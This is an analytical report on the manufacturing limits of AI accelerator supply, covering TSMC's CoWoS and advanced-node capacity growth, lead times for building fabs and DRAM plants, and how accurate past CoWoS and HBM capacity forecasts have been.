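TSMC published its own growth rates before a technology symposium in May 2026. According to The Standard, which carried the Reuters report, the company expects:

- CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027
- combined capacity for N2 and its successor A16 to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028
- demand for AI accelerator wafers to rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026
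- to build nine phases of wafer fabs and packaging plants in 2026 (a phase is one section of a factory site, with its own production lines)

An 11-fold rise over four years is a factor of 1.82 a year, almost the same as TSMC's rate for CoWoS. The two rates should be similar if most accelerators need both these wafers and CoWoS packaging. But the 11-fold figure covers only wafers for AI, and total capacity for making such wafers grew much more slowly.

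N2 growth may also slow within the two years that the 70% annual figure covers. At that rate, capacity would grow by a factor of 2.9 in total. TSMC forecast in October that N2 capacity will more than double in 2027. If that forecast uses the same measure, growth in 2028 would be at most about 45%, and N2 would follow the same path as N5, with very fast growth that soon slows.

Nine phases a year is about twice TSMC's historical average of four, according to Tom's Hardware. Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's operations chiefs, said in September that the company was building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad at the same time, where it used to build four or five at most (聯合新聞網's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026)). Building twice as many phases doubles the capacity TSMC adds each year, but not its total capacity, because it already has a very large stock of lines.

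### Why the rates differ so much

TSMC's planned capacity growth for 2019 varied widely depending on which manufacturing processes are counted. N7 capacity nearly tripled. Cadence, a design-software company, reported from a TSMC event that combined N10 and N7 capacity was due to rise by only 50%. Total capacity was due to rise by 2%, according to McLellan (2019), in *TSMC*.

Conversion explains most of the difference. SemiWiki reported that N7 could use the same equipment as N10, so TSMC converted N10 capacity to N7. TSMC expected the two nodes' combined capacity to reach 1.1 million wafers a year by the end of 2019, about 370,000 more than a year earlier. A 2% rise in the company's total capacity of 12 million wafers is only 240,000, so some other lines must have shrunk or changed over to the new node.

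The same thing had happened a few years before. Cadence reported in 2016 that N20 and N16 capacity had tripled since 2014, while TSMC expected its total capacity to grow by 10% that year. Part of N3's growth now comes from capacity taken from N5.

CoWoS capacity grew quickly for a different reason: it started very small. At the end of 2023 it was about 14,500 wafers a month, less than 2% of the world's advanced logic capacity at the end of 2024. TSMC could double it by adding fewer wafers a month than a single large logic fab makes. TSMC also saved time by moving into existing buildings. One of them, the former display factory in Tainan, could account for up to two-thirds of the growth in CoWoS capacity in 2026 if most of its lines opened that year.

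HBM also started from a small base, and memory makers expanded it largely by diverting DRAM wafers from other products. Total wafer capacity, however, grows only when manufacturers build new factories or get more wafers out of old ones.

### How long AI can grow by taking over capacity

Suppose AI chips use 10% of a node family's wafers, and their output doubles every year while total capacity grows by 10%. The table starts from a total capacity of 100.

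| Year | Total wafers | AI chips | Left for other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 110 | 20 | 90 |
| 2 | 121 | 40 | 81 |
| 3 | 133 | 80 | 53 |
| 4 | 146 | 160 needed | none, and 14 short |

In the first year, AI takes all of the new capacity, and other products get as many wafers as before. By the third year, phones, PCs and everything else get 41% fewer wafers than at the start. In the fourth year, AI needs more wafers than are produced in total.

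The general formula is

years = ln(largest possible share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(AI growth factor ÷ total growth factor)

With a starting share of 10% and no limit on AI's share, the doubling lasts 3.9 years. If other products keep half of the wafers, it lasts 2.7 years. Faster growth in the total extends the doubling only modestly. At 25% a year, TSMC's rate for N3 and N5, it lasts 4.9 years with no limit on AI's share.

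These factors apply to wafers. Dean expects computing power per unit of chip area to improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, so for computing power to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the number of wafers used for AI has to grow by a factor of only about 1.85. At that rate, and with total capacity growing by 10% a year, AI could go from using a tenth of all wafers to using all of them in 4.4 years.

AI is already well into this process at N3. If N3 capacity grew by 25% in 2027, the rise in AI's share that SemiAnalysis expects, from just under 60% to 86%, would multiply AI's supply of N3 wafers by about 1.8. In 2028, with the same growth in capacity, that supply could grow by a factor of at most 1.45, even if AI took every remaining N3 wafer. After that, it could grow only as fast as N3 capacity, unless designers moved to N2.

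Dean anticipated this change of pace. He estimated that AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 lines in 2023, and that their production could double each year without using more than about 40% of those lines by 2027. After 2027, he expected limited wafer supply to slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year, which is close to the long-run growth rate of TSMC's advanced capacity.

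### The growth test

A scenario's growth can be tested with one ratio:

growth ratio = required yearly factor ÷ highest sustained factor for that input at that scale

Manufacturers have already grown as fast as the scenario requires if the ratio is below 1. If it is above 1, they would have to beat their record, and the scenario should include an explanation of how they could do so.

The numerator has to be in wafers or gigabytes, since growth in H100e includes improvements in the chips. The denominator should come from a period when the input was already large, and it should be an average over at least two years unless the scenario needs only one year of fast growth. If AI shares the input with other products, one has to combine growth in capacity with growth in AI's share, as in the N3 example.

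In a scenario where accelerator output, measured in H100e, triples in 2027 and again in 2028, output rises ninefold over the two years. If Rubin is as fast as Dean projects, a complete switch from B300s to Rubins would cut the CoWoS wafers needed per H100e by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, but the industry would get that saving only once. The scenario would therefore still require 4.2 to 6.1 times as many CoWoS wafers after two years, or growth by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 each year.

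The ratio is 1.0 to 1.2 when compared with the average of 2.1 since 2023, which looks almost achievable. But much of that average comes from 2024, when CoWoS capacity was still tiny. The ratio is 1.1 to 1.3 when compared with the average of 1.86 from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026.

The required growth looks harder to achieve in absolute terms. If monthly capacity has to grow in step with output, TSMC would need to go from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to between 540,000 and 800,000 at the end of 2028. That means adding at least 410,000 in two years, after adding about 92,500 in the previous two. Current forecasts are far lower. TecnoAndroid reports 260,000 for the end of 2028, and 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* gives a Taiwanese broker's estimate of 220,000. Those figures imply that capacity will grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4 a year from the end of 2026.

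A ratio slightly above 1 is a bigger problem than it looks, because the record growth started from a smaller base and the excess compounds. If the ratio stays at 1.2 for three years, the scenario needs 1.7 times as much capacity as record growth would provide. But the CoWoS estimates are too imprecise for a ratio within about 10% of 1 to show whether a scenario needs faster growth than the record.

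### Whether past growth is a fair limit

The history partly supports the objection that these maxima reflect what customers wanted and what manufacturers were willing to spend, and that factories could have grown faster. TSMC chose to grow by only 2% in 2019, and SEMI attributed the slowdown of 2023 to weak demand for memory and logic. When demand rose, TSMC raised its plans. In 2024 it expected CoWoS capacity to grow by just over 60% a year from 2022 to 2026. The newer rate of 80% would put 2026 capacity about 60% above the earlier plan, if growth is even.

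Spending is also rising. TSMC will invest more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan. For 2027, 张 cites analysts' forecasts of $75 billion to $90 billion, all above the 2026 budget.

But TSMC also needs machines for its new buildings. Hou said that by July, TSMC needed 1.9 times as many tools for 2026 as it had originally estimated. Its capital budget rose by only about 15% over the same period (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*), and nearly every other chipmaker is trying to buy tools too. TSMC has reportedly stopped bargaining over price to get its equipment on time (Tom's Hardware). Chen reports that packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive.

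Forecasts of equipment sales don't suggest a sudden jump either. I-Connect007's *SEMI Sees Double-Digit Growth in 300mm Fab Spending Through 2027* puts expected spending on 300 mm equipment at $151 billion in 2027, up 14%, followed by rises of 3% in 2028 and 11% in 2029. These figures imply about $440 billion for 2026 to 2028, up from $374 billion in an earlier SEMI forecast. Even a much larger revision would have a modest effect on total capacity. If additions rise in proportion to spending, doubling equipment spending would raise growth in world wafer capacity from 7% to 14% a year.

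Memory makers have another reason for caution, because they built too much before the losses of 2023. They are spending heavily again, and EMSNow reports that DRAM equipment spending should rise 29% in 2026, to $37 billion. But much of this goes to newer generations of DRAM and to HBM, which is why SEMI expects so little growth in wafers.

The objection is therefore strongest for packaging, where TSMC has already expanded beyond its earlier plans. It is weakest for total wafer capacity, because even doubling equipment orders would leave growth far below what fast scenarios need. Forecasters can reasonably assume CoWoS growth somewhat above the recent factor of 1.86 if they also explain where the tools would come from. For advanced logic after 2027, sustaining a factor much above 1.3 would require the whole equipment industry to change, because AI will already be using most of the wafers that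 other products can give up.

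## How long new fabs, packaging lines and memory plants take

Past growth rates cover the industry as a whole, but a scenario with a fixed date also depends on whether particular plants can be ready by then. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on a 2026 earnings call quoted by SemiWiki that a new fab generally takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Data centres take less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months, according to Patel.

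### The stages of a new plant

1. Decision: the board approves the money, and engineers complete the design.
2. Shell and cleanroom: builders put up the frame, then fit out the cleanrooms.
3. Tools: the company orders machines, ideally during construction, and installs them once a cleanroom opens.
4. Qualification: engineers run test wafers until the process meets its specification, and customers test the first products.
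5. Yield ramp: the plant adds machines and wafers while engineers reduce the share of faulty dies.
6. Full volume: the installed machines run at their planned rate.

The table gives typical durations in months. The logic and DRAM ranges come mostly from the plants described below. Less is public about CoWoS lines, so most of that column is a rough estimate.

| Stage | Advanced logic fab | CoWoS line in an existing building | DRAM plant |
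|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to start of building | rarely published | none | 6–11 |
| Building to first cleanroom | 12–20 | none if space is ready | 22–24 |
| Tool delivery | overlaps with building | 7–9 | overlaps with building |
| Installation and qualification | 9–17 | 3–6 | 8–10 |
| **Decision to first output** | **24–36** | **10–15** | **36–45** |
| Ramp to full volume | 12–24 more | 6–12 more | 12–24 more (assumed) |

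### Logic fabs in Taiwan and Arizona

TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, built for N5, had a fast schedule. TSMC broke ground in January 2018, planned to move in tools in early 2019 and began volume production in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years after the start. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years. Construction began in 2021, and commercial production started in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan.

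When TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022, it planned to start production in 2026. In April 2024 it moved the date to 2028. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* later reported a target of the second half of 2027, which TSMC narrowed in October 2026 to the third quarter of 2027. 张 reports that the building is finished and tools are being installed. Installation began in the second half of 2026, so volume production will start about 9 to 14 months after that if the schedule holds. Construction of a third Arizona fab began in 2025, and *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心－多線並進 護城河加深、加寬* (周, 2026) reports that it could contribute from 2028 at the earliest.

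The date a fab is announced is a poor guide to when the company decided to build it. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional N3 fab in Tainan that should start volume production in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later. That is faster than Wei's rule allows, so TSMC had probably begun site preparation or construction before it told investors. SemiWiki quotes the company as saying it works with customers at least two to three years in advance.

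Construction can also pause while the published date stays the same. A 2026 Tom's Hardware list of TSMC's fabs described construction of the second fab in Japan as stalled, but TSMC said in October that it was on track for 2028. A forecaster should give that fab less weight than the second Arizona fab, which already has tools.

### Packaging lines

TSMC bought a former display factory in Tainan from Innolux in August 2024. If the plant reaches the expected 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, the conversion will have taken about 27 months from purchase to high-volume production. TSMC began building its Zhunan packaging plant from scratch in 2020 and opened it in June 2023. Demand for packaging was much weaker during the Zhunan project, so the two timelines aren't directly comparable.

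Adding tools to a packaging building that already has room is quicker. Delivery takes seven to nine months, and installation and qualification take another three to six, so a new line could start about a year after the order. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona still needed a building in May 2026, when TrendForce reported that TSMC expected to start construction that year.

### Memory plants

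Memory makers publish more dates. The dates in the table come from company statements, except the one for first output at Yongin Y2, which is an estimate based on the assumption that installation takes as long as at Y1.

| Plant | Decision or announcement | Building starts | First cleanroom | First output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | April 2024 | April 2024 | October 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
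| SK Hynix Yongin Y1 | July 2024 | February 2025 | February 2027 | Q4 2027 |
| SK Hynix Yongin Y2 | August 2026 | July 2027 | June 2029 | February–April 2030 |
| SK Hynix Indiana (HBM packaging) | April 2024 | no figure | second half of 2028 | Q3 2029 |
| Micron Idaho, first fab | September 2022 | 2023 | no figure | mid-2027 |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek P5 | November 2025 (restart) | restarted 2025 | no figure | 2028 |

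Yongin Y1 has the most complete record. Evertiq's *SK hynix to Invest $15 billion in Yongin Semiconductor Cluster* (2026) reports that SK Hynix approved the first investment in July 2024 and later moved the opening of the first cleanroom from May to February 2027. SK Hynix had begun ordering tools by July 2026, initially for about 20,000 wafers a month, according to Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (2026). *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026) reports that the first production wafers should ship in the fourth quarter of 2027. They would then ship 39 to 41 months after the investment decision and 8 to 10 months after the cleanroom opens.

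The first installation is small compared with the building. At 20,000 wafers a month, it would add about 1.3% to the three large makers' DRAM wafer output. If all of those wafers went to HBM and each yielded 1,000 GB, a year's output would supply about 800,000 B300s. SK Hynix plans to complete all six of Y1's cleanrooms by 2030, according to 조, in *[르포] 31조원 투입한 용인 첫 팹 윤곽…SK하이닉스, 2027년 양산 준비 박차*.

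M15X took only 18 months from the decision to a cleanroom, but SK Hynix had first announced the plant in 2022 and then postponed it, so it had already done some of the preparation. Samsung paused P5 in early 2024 before resuming work. Before the memory slump of 2023, Micron planned to have its first Idaho cleanroom space in 2025. These delays came partly from weak demand, so the time from announcement to output overstates how long a plant takes when its owner is in a hurry.

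SK Hynix's Indiana plant will package HBM but won't make DRAM wafers. The company originally planned to start production there in the second half of 2028. It now expects to make HBM4E from the third quarter of 2029 and eventually process hundreds of thousands of wafers a year, according to CTV News' *SK Hynix to start AI chip volume production in Indiana in 2029*. Adding the plant's capacity to the output of the company's Korean DRAM fabs would count some of the same memory twice.

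SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said in March 2026 that securing more wafers for memory takes at least four to five years, according to The Korea Times (2026). In June, he said that a new fab takes at least three years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to double wafer production within five years, chief says*. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity over five years* reports that he estimated more than five years for a fab on a new site. He was probably measuring between different stages each time. Y1's schedule supports the three-year minimum for first output on a prepared site, and another one to two years of ramp-up brings the total to four or five.

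### Counting back from a target date

The latest useful decision date follows from subtracting each step:

latest decision = target date − installation in the data centre − packaging and testing − wafer production − plant lead time

For accelerators to be running on 31 December 2027, their logic wafers must enter production by about mid-March so that the dies are finished by about mid-June. An N3 wafer has roughly 70 layers, which take 10 to 15 weeks at a typical pace of 1 to 1.5 days per layer. The DRAM wafers must be finished by early June if stacking and testing take two months, because the accelerators must enter packaging by early August.

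Subtracting the plant lead times gives the decision dates below. In each range, the earlier date is for a slow project and the later date for a fast one.

| Accelerators running at the end of | New logic fab, first output | New logic fab, full volume | New DRAM plant, first output | DRAM tools for a waiting shell | CoWoS tools for an existing building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Mar 2024–Mar 2025 | Mar 2022–Mar 2024 | Sep 2023–Jun 2024 | Jan–Mar 2026 | May–Oct 2026 |
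| 2028 | Mar 2025–Mar 2026 | Mar 2023–Mar 2025 | Sep 2024–Jun 2025 | Jan–Mar 2027 | May–Oct 2027 |
| 2029 | Mar 2026–Mar 2027 | Mar 2024–Mar 2026 | Sep 2025–Jun 2026 | Jan–Mar 2028 | May–Oct 2028 |
| 2030 | Mar 2027–Mar 2028 | Mar 2025–Mar 2027 | Sep 2026–Jun 2027 | Jan–Mar 2029 | May–Oct 2029 |

The column for waiting shells uses Y1's 15 to 17 months from tool orders to first wafers. All these dates are for a plant that contributes only at the very end of the year. To supply accelerators throughout the year, a plant needs a decision about a year earlier.

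By November 2026, every date in the first row had passed. Only new plants already under way can still add to the stock running at the end of 2027, and they add little. Suppose a fab ramps up steadily over 18 months. If the first new N3 fab in Tainan started in January 2027, the earliest date in TSMC's target window, it would have made about 7% of a full year's output by mid-June. The second Arizona fab would add about a quarter of a year's output to the 2028 stock.

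Google seems to have run into this limit in late 2025. According to Patel, who partly inferred this from supply-chain data, Google asked TSMC for more wafers and learned that it could get perhaps 5–10% more for 2026 and larger increases only in 2027.

Manufacturing capacity in 2028 and 2029 depends on buildings that companies have already started. Companies can still order tools for empty cleanrooms and add packaging lines, but a DRAM plant approved in late 2026 would normally be too late for either year. A logic fab built quickly could still produce its first wafers in time for the 2029 stock.

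The 2030 stock is less settled, but the deadlines for approving new plants come sooner than one might expect. TSMC could approve a logic fab as late as early 2028 and still get some output in time, but it would have to approve the fab by March 2027 to reach full volume. New DRAM plants would need approval by mid-2027 at the latest. Yongin Y2 would supply only two to four months of early production before the DRAM cut-off in June 2030, so most of SK Hynix's added supply for that year would have to come from Y1 and M15X.

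### Does this imply a memory shortage until 2030?

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the memory shortage to be worst in 2027 (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*) and to last through the end of 2030 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*, 2026). Chey has put the industry's shortfall at more than 20% through 2030.

The plant dates support the forecast for 2027 much better than the one for 2030. SK Hynix plans to double its wafer capacity within five years, which means growth of about 15% a year. SK hynix (2026), the announcement of Y2, cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that demand for DRAM and flash will grow 19% a year to 2030. If that figure measures bits, SK Hynix could keep pace with demand by raising the bits per wafer by only 3.5% a year.

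A shortage through 2030 therefore requires something else, such as demand above Omdia's forecast or slower expansion by other makers. The shift to HBM could also be enough, because it reduces the bits per wafer. SK Hynix's finance chief says that shrinking the circuits is becoming a less effective way to raise output, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*. Memory makers benefit from forecasts of a shortage, because customers who fear one sign long contracts.

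### What can shorten the schedule

Building shells in advance saves the most time. At Y1, the first wafers follow the reported tool orders by 15 to 17 months and the investment decision by 39 to 41 months, so a company with an empty building can respond to demand about two years sooner. SK Hynix now builds the shells of its new fabs early, then opens cleanrooms in stages and brings in tools as demand requires. A forecaster shouldn't count an announced building as capacity until its owner has ordered the tools.

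A site that already has power and water saves less time. SK Hynix chose Cheongju for its M17 flash-memory plant because it could build there fastest. The first cleanroom should open 28 months after the decision, compared with 34 months for Yongin Y2. M17 won't make HBM, but the six-month difference is a useful estimate of the time such a site could save for other plants.

A chipmaker that buys a fab with a finished cleanroom can still wait a long time for output. In January 2026, Micron agreed in principle to buy such a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker PSMC. Micron expected meaningful DRAM output from the second half of 2027, about 18 to 23 months after the agreement.

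Converting N5 lines to N3 should also be faster than building a new fab, but TSMC hasn't published how long a conversion takes.

Ordering tools early keeps the finished building from standing empty while they are delivered. If Y1's tools take seven months to arrive, waiting to order them until the cleanroom opened in February 2027 would have delayed SK Hynix's first wafers to mid-2028. Y1's schedule already includes this time saving, so a forecaster can't subtract it again.

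TSMC also says that AI-assisted checks have cut the time needed to validate new tools and reach volume production by more than 20%. That would shorten an installation stage of 9 to 14 months by about two to three months. For CoWoS, TSMC also reports a 30% cut in the time from development to volume production, but this matters mainly for new versions of the package and doesn't mean that another line for an existing version can open 30% sooner.

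New materials can take even longer. Evaluating one takes six months to two years, an executive at the equipment maker TES said, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix's $655 million chip test bed*. The test bed, called Trinity Fab, will have 51 production-grade tools inside Y1. Its operator hopes to cut commercialisation time by at least 30% but hasn't explained the estimate.

Higher yield is one of the few ways to get more from plants that are already running. If the share of DRAM dies that end up in working HBM stacks rose from 70% to 80%, the same wafers would give 14% more memory. Packaging yield has less room to improve. TSMC has reached a 98% yield on its 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages, according to TrendForce, so perfect yield would add about 2% more packages.

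## How accurate forecasts of packaging and memory capacity have been

Checking a compute forecast for a future year against manufacturing capacity requires a forecast of that capacity. Several forecasts made in mid-2023 of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 were too low by a factor of about two. Since then, forecasts made about a year ahead have mostly come within 30% of later estimates.

The error can be measured with one ratio:

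ratio = later estimate ÷ forecast

A ratio of 2 means capacity was twice the forecast, and a ratio below 1 means the forecast was too high. Where a source gives a range, the ratios below use its midpoint.

### CoWoS forecasts since 2023

*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), from the market-research firm Creative Strategies, compares forecasts from 2023 and 2024 with later figures. It cites an August 2023 forecast of 25,000 to 30,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2025. By January 2025, another model in the firm's archive showed more than 80,000 a month for the fourth quarter of 2025, or 2.7 to 3.2 times as many. According to the 2023 forecast, CoWoS was also unlikely to remain a serious bottleneck after 2024, but capacity was still short in July 2026.

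The 2023 forecast was at most about half of later estimates, but the size of this miss depends on how one reads the forecast. Bajarin compares it with another forecast. Later estimates of 65,000–75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 are about 2.5 times the 2023 forecast, but they cover only TSMC, while the 2023 forecast covered the whole industry. Adding the 17,000 wafers a month that DIGITIMES expected from Amkor and ASE raises the ratio to about 3.2. If the 2023 forecast meant the average for 2025, the ratio for TSMC alone is about 2.

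Other forecasts from mid-2023 also assumed slow growth. TrendForce's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023) forecast that packaging capacity would grow by only 30–40% in 2024, "given the readiness of related equipment". DigiTimes reports gave two different figures for the end of 2024, cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities* and *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. JPMorgan's forecast, reported in TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023), was much closer. According to TrendForce, TSMC planned to double capacity and suggested in July 2023 that the shortage could ease by the end of 2024.

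Forecasts for 2024 improved once TSMC began placing orders. TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023) relayed a figure 20% above the doubling target, implying that the target was about 29,000. The following March, equipment makers received new orders for delivery in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024).

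TSMC's purchase of the Tainan display factory in August 2024 changed the outlook for 2025 and 2026. Chen and Shen based their forecasts in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* on the added space. By October, the Taiwanese financial site MoneyDJ had reported a higher figure for 2025, and TechSpot had reported a very high one for 2026. Two later forecasts for 2026 come from TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) and Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025).

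The table gives TSMC's capacity in thousands of wafers a month, except for the industry forecast that Bajarin cites. The 2026 ratios are provisional because the year isn't over.

| Made | Forecaster | Reported by | Year-end | Forecast | Later estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | TrendForce | TrendForce | 2024 | 16–17 | 35–40 | 2.3 |
| 2023 | DigiTimes | Tom's Hardware | 2024 | 14.5–16.6 | 35–40 | 2.4 |
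| 2023 | DigiTimes | Tom's Hardware | 2024 | 20 | 35–40 | 1.9 |
| July 2023 | TSMC | TrendForce | 2024 | about 29 | 35–40 | 1.3 |
| Aug 2023 | JPMorgan | TrendForce | 2024 | 28–30 | 35–40 | 1.3 |
| Nov 2023 | UDN | TrendForce | 2024 | 35 | 35–40 | 1.1 |
| Mar 2024 | MoneyDJ | TrendForce | 2024 | over 40 | 35–40 | 0.9 |
| Aug 2023 | Unnamed firm | Bajarin | 2025 | 25–30 | 65–75 | 2.5 |
| Aug 2024 | DigiTimes | Chen and Shen | 2025 | 60 | 65–75 | 1.2 |
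| Aug 2024 | DIGITIMES Research | DIGITIMES | 2025 | over 65 | 65–75 | 1.1 |
| Oct 2024 | MoneyDJ | TrendForce | 2025 | 80 | 65–75 | 0.9 |
| Feb 2025 | Unnamed insiders | SemiMedia | 2025 | 75–80 | 65–75 | 0.9 |
| Aug 2024 | DigiTimes | Chen and Shen | 2026 | 70–80 | 120–140 | 1.7 |
| Oct 2024 | Unnamed report | TechSpot | 2026 | 140–150 | 120–140 | 0.9 |
| Dec 2024 | Commercial Times | TrendForce | 2026 | 90 | 120–140 | 1.4 |
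| Nov 2025 | Morgan Stanley | Deep News | 2026 | 120–130 | 120–140 | 1.0 |

Forecasts for 2027 are still rising. In March 2026, KGI's *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026) raised its year-end figure from 155,000 to 170,000. By June, a broker cited by 聯合新聞網 had raised its forecast from 170,000 to 180,000, and in July Chen reported talk of at least 200,000. The rise from 155,000 to 200,000 is 29% in about four months, although the figures come from different forecasters. Longer-range forecasts have been the least accurate. In February 2025, SemiMedia reported that TSMC would not reach 150,000 until 2028 or 2029, but it may now pass that level in 2027.

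### HBM forecasts

Micron has regularly updated its forecast for the HBM market. Over 18 months, it brought its expected date for a $100 billion market forward by three years.

| Date of Micron's statement | Market in 2024 | Market in 2025 | When it reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $16 billion | no figure | by 2030 |
| June 2025 | $18 billion | $35 billion | no figure |
| December 2025 | no figure | about $35 billion | 2028 |
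| June 2026 | no figure | no figure | 2027 |

The first forecast, reported in TechRadar's *Micron wants a bigger slice of the $100 billion HBM market*, was that the HBM market would quadruple to about $64 billion by 2028. A year later, Micron expected around $100 billion for 2028, 1.6 times as much (MarketBeat, 2025). The forecast for 2025 held up better. Micron gave a figure of $35 billion in the June 2025 *Earnings call transcript* and still used it in December. In June 2026, Micron's finance chief said the market would "easily" cross $100 billion in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *No Stopping Micron For Now*.

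Price could explain most of that last change. In December 2025 Micron assumed growth of 40% a year, which would bring the market to $69 billion in 2027. HBM demand in 2026 is about 35 billion gigabits, and a 30% rise would make it about 46 billion in 2027. At 2026 prices of $1.50 to $2.05 per gigabit, that volume would be worth $68 billion to $93 billion. So the market may reach $100 billion a year earlier even if customers buy little or no more memory than Micron had expected.

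Volume forecasts are rarer, but one missed by about as much as the CoWoS forecasts did. In June 2023, TrendForce expected AI accelerators to carry 290 million gigabytes of HBM that year and at least 30% more in 2024, which puts its minimum for 2024 at about 377 million. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used $12.1 billion of HBM in 2024. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, that is 0.8 to 1.0 billion gigabytes, or 2.1 to 2.7 times TrendForce's minimum.

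Even near-term forecasts can change a lot. After Micron reported results in March 2026, analysts raised their average estimate of its HBM revenue from $3.1 billion to $3.7 billion for the next quarter and from $11.7 billion to $13.2 billion for the fiscal year, according to S&P Global (2026).

Bajarin compares a late-2023 forecast of $130 billion in total memory sales for 2024 with actual sales of $165 billion. In a model published in 2024, DRAM and flash revenue levelled off at $214 billion in 2026. Creative Strategies now expects $550 billion to $570 billion for that year, about 2.6 times as much. Only the 2024 comparison tests a forecast against reported sales, because the higher 2026 figure is the firm's own forecast.

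### Delays and false alarms

The highest forecasts from late 2024, however, look 10–15% too high so far. Analysts had just seen TSMC beat every earlier estimate and buy a large factory, and they may have overcorrected.

In early 2025, rumours of cut orders suggested a much larger drop. Wccftech quoted a Nomura note that Nvidia could cut its CoWoS-S orders by up to 80% because of weaker demand for Hopper. In SemiMedia's breakdown for 2025, CoWoS-S made up only a little over 20,000 of the 75,000 or more wafers planned per month. Even if Nvidia had used all of that, an 80% cut would have affected about a fifth of total capacity. Morgan Stanley reported that AMD and Broadcom were also giving up CoWoS-S capacity, which Nvidia could convert to CoWoS-L. By April, Chen and Wu reported in *TSMC's AI chip plans remain on track* that capacity was still within the forecast range and due to double. The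 rumours had some basis for CoWoS-S but poorly predicted total capacity.

Capacity can also arrive on time but produce fewer accelerators than expected. CoWoS-L had low yields before the mask change in late 2024. For illustration, a line that yields 80% instead of 97% produces about 18% fewer working packages from the same wafers.

Customer approval often delays memory supply. Samsung struggled for much of 2024 and 2025 to get its HBM3E through Nvidia's tests, so its DRAM lines counted as potential HBM supply well before Nvidia could use their output. Epoch AI lists changing HBM3E qualification dates among the reasons supply didn't grow smoothly from quarter to quarter.

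HBM4 had a similar problem in 2026. In the same note that raised its CoWoS forecast, KGI cut its estimate of Rubin's share of Nvidia's 2026 packaging from over 50% to below 50%. KGI expected a redesign of SK Hynix's base die to delay shipments by about three months. If HBM supply grows by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 a year, a three-month delay across all producers would make supply on a given date 10–15% lower than it would have been without the delay.

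### Why the forecasts missed

The largest errors came from underestimating demand. Bajarin describes a March 2023 forecast that assumed 40 to 60 large-model projects over the next 12 to 24 months, which would need GPUs worth $10 billion to $15 billion in total. It left out most of the demand from people using the finished models. A June 2023 model put the whole 2027 market for AI computing chips at $125 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $75.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, though that includes networking and complete systems.

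TSMC's plans depend on its customers' forecasts, so errors in those forecasts can carry over into the plans. Morgan Stanley raised its estimate for 2026 by 20–30% after Jensen Huang visited Taiwan and TSMC decided to add 20,000 N3 wafers a month. One large customer's decision can therefore make a careful survey of existing plans out of date.

Analysts also count different things. DIGITIMES Research's 2024 forecasts for TSMC, Amkor and ASE add up to 82,000 wafers a month, close to the 80,000 that others gave for TSMC alone. Year-end rates can also mislead about output during the year. When KGI added 15,000 wafers a month to its forecast for the end of 2027, it expected only about 1% more revenue that year, because most of the expansion comes in the second half.

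If packages get larger, a forecast can overestimate the number of accelerators even when it underestimates wafer capacity. JPMorgan's August 2023 estimate implied 4.1 to 4.2 million H100s for Nvidia in 2024. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year, even though TSMC ended the year with more CoWoS capacity than JPMorgan had expected. Nvidia also used part of its share of that capacity for H20s and for the first Blackwells, whose interposers are nearly twice as large. Bajarin attributes the error in the packaging forecast partly to designers' early move to packages with several dies, which increased demand for CoWoS wafers.

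The main risk in memory forecasts is mistaking higher prices for higher output. Micron's revenue more than quadrupled to $54.2 billion in the quarter that ended in early September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. But DRAM shipments, measured in bits, grow by only 20–25% in 2026, according to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary*. If Micron's own shipments grew at about that rate, its prices more than tripled.

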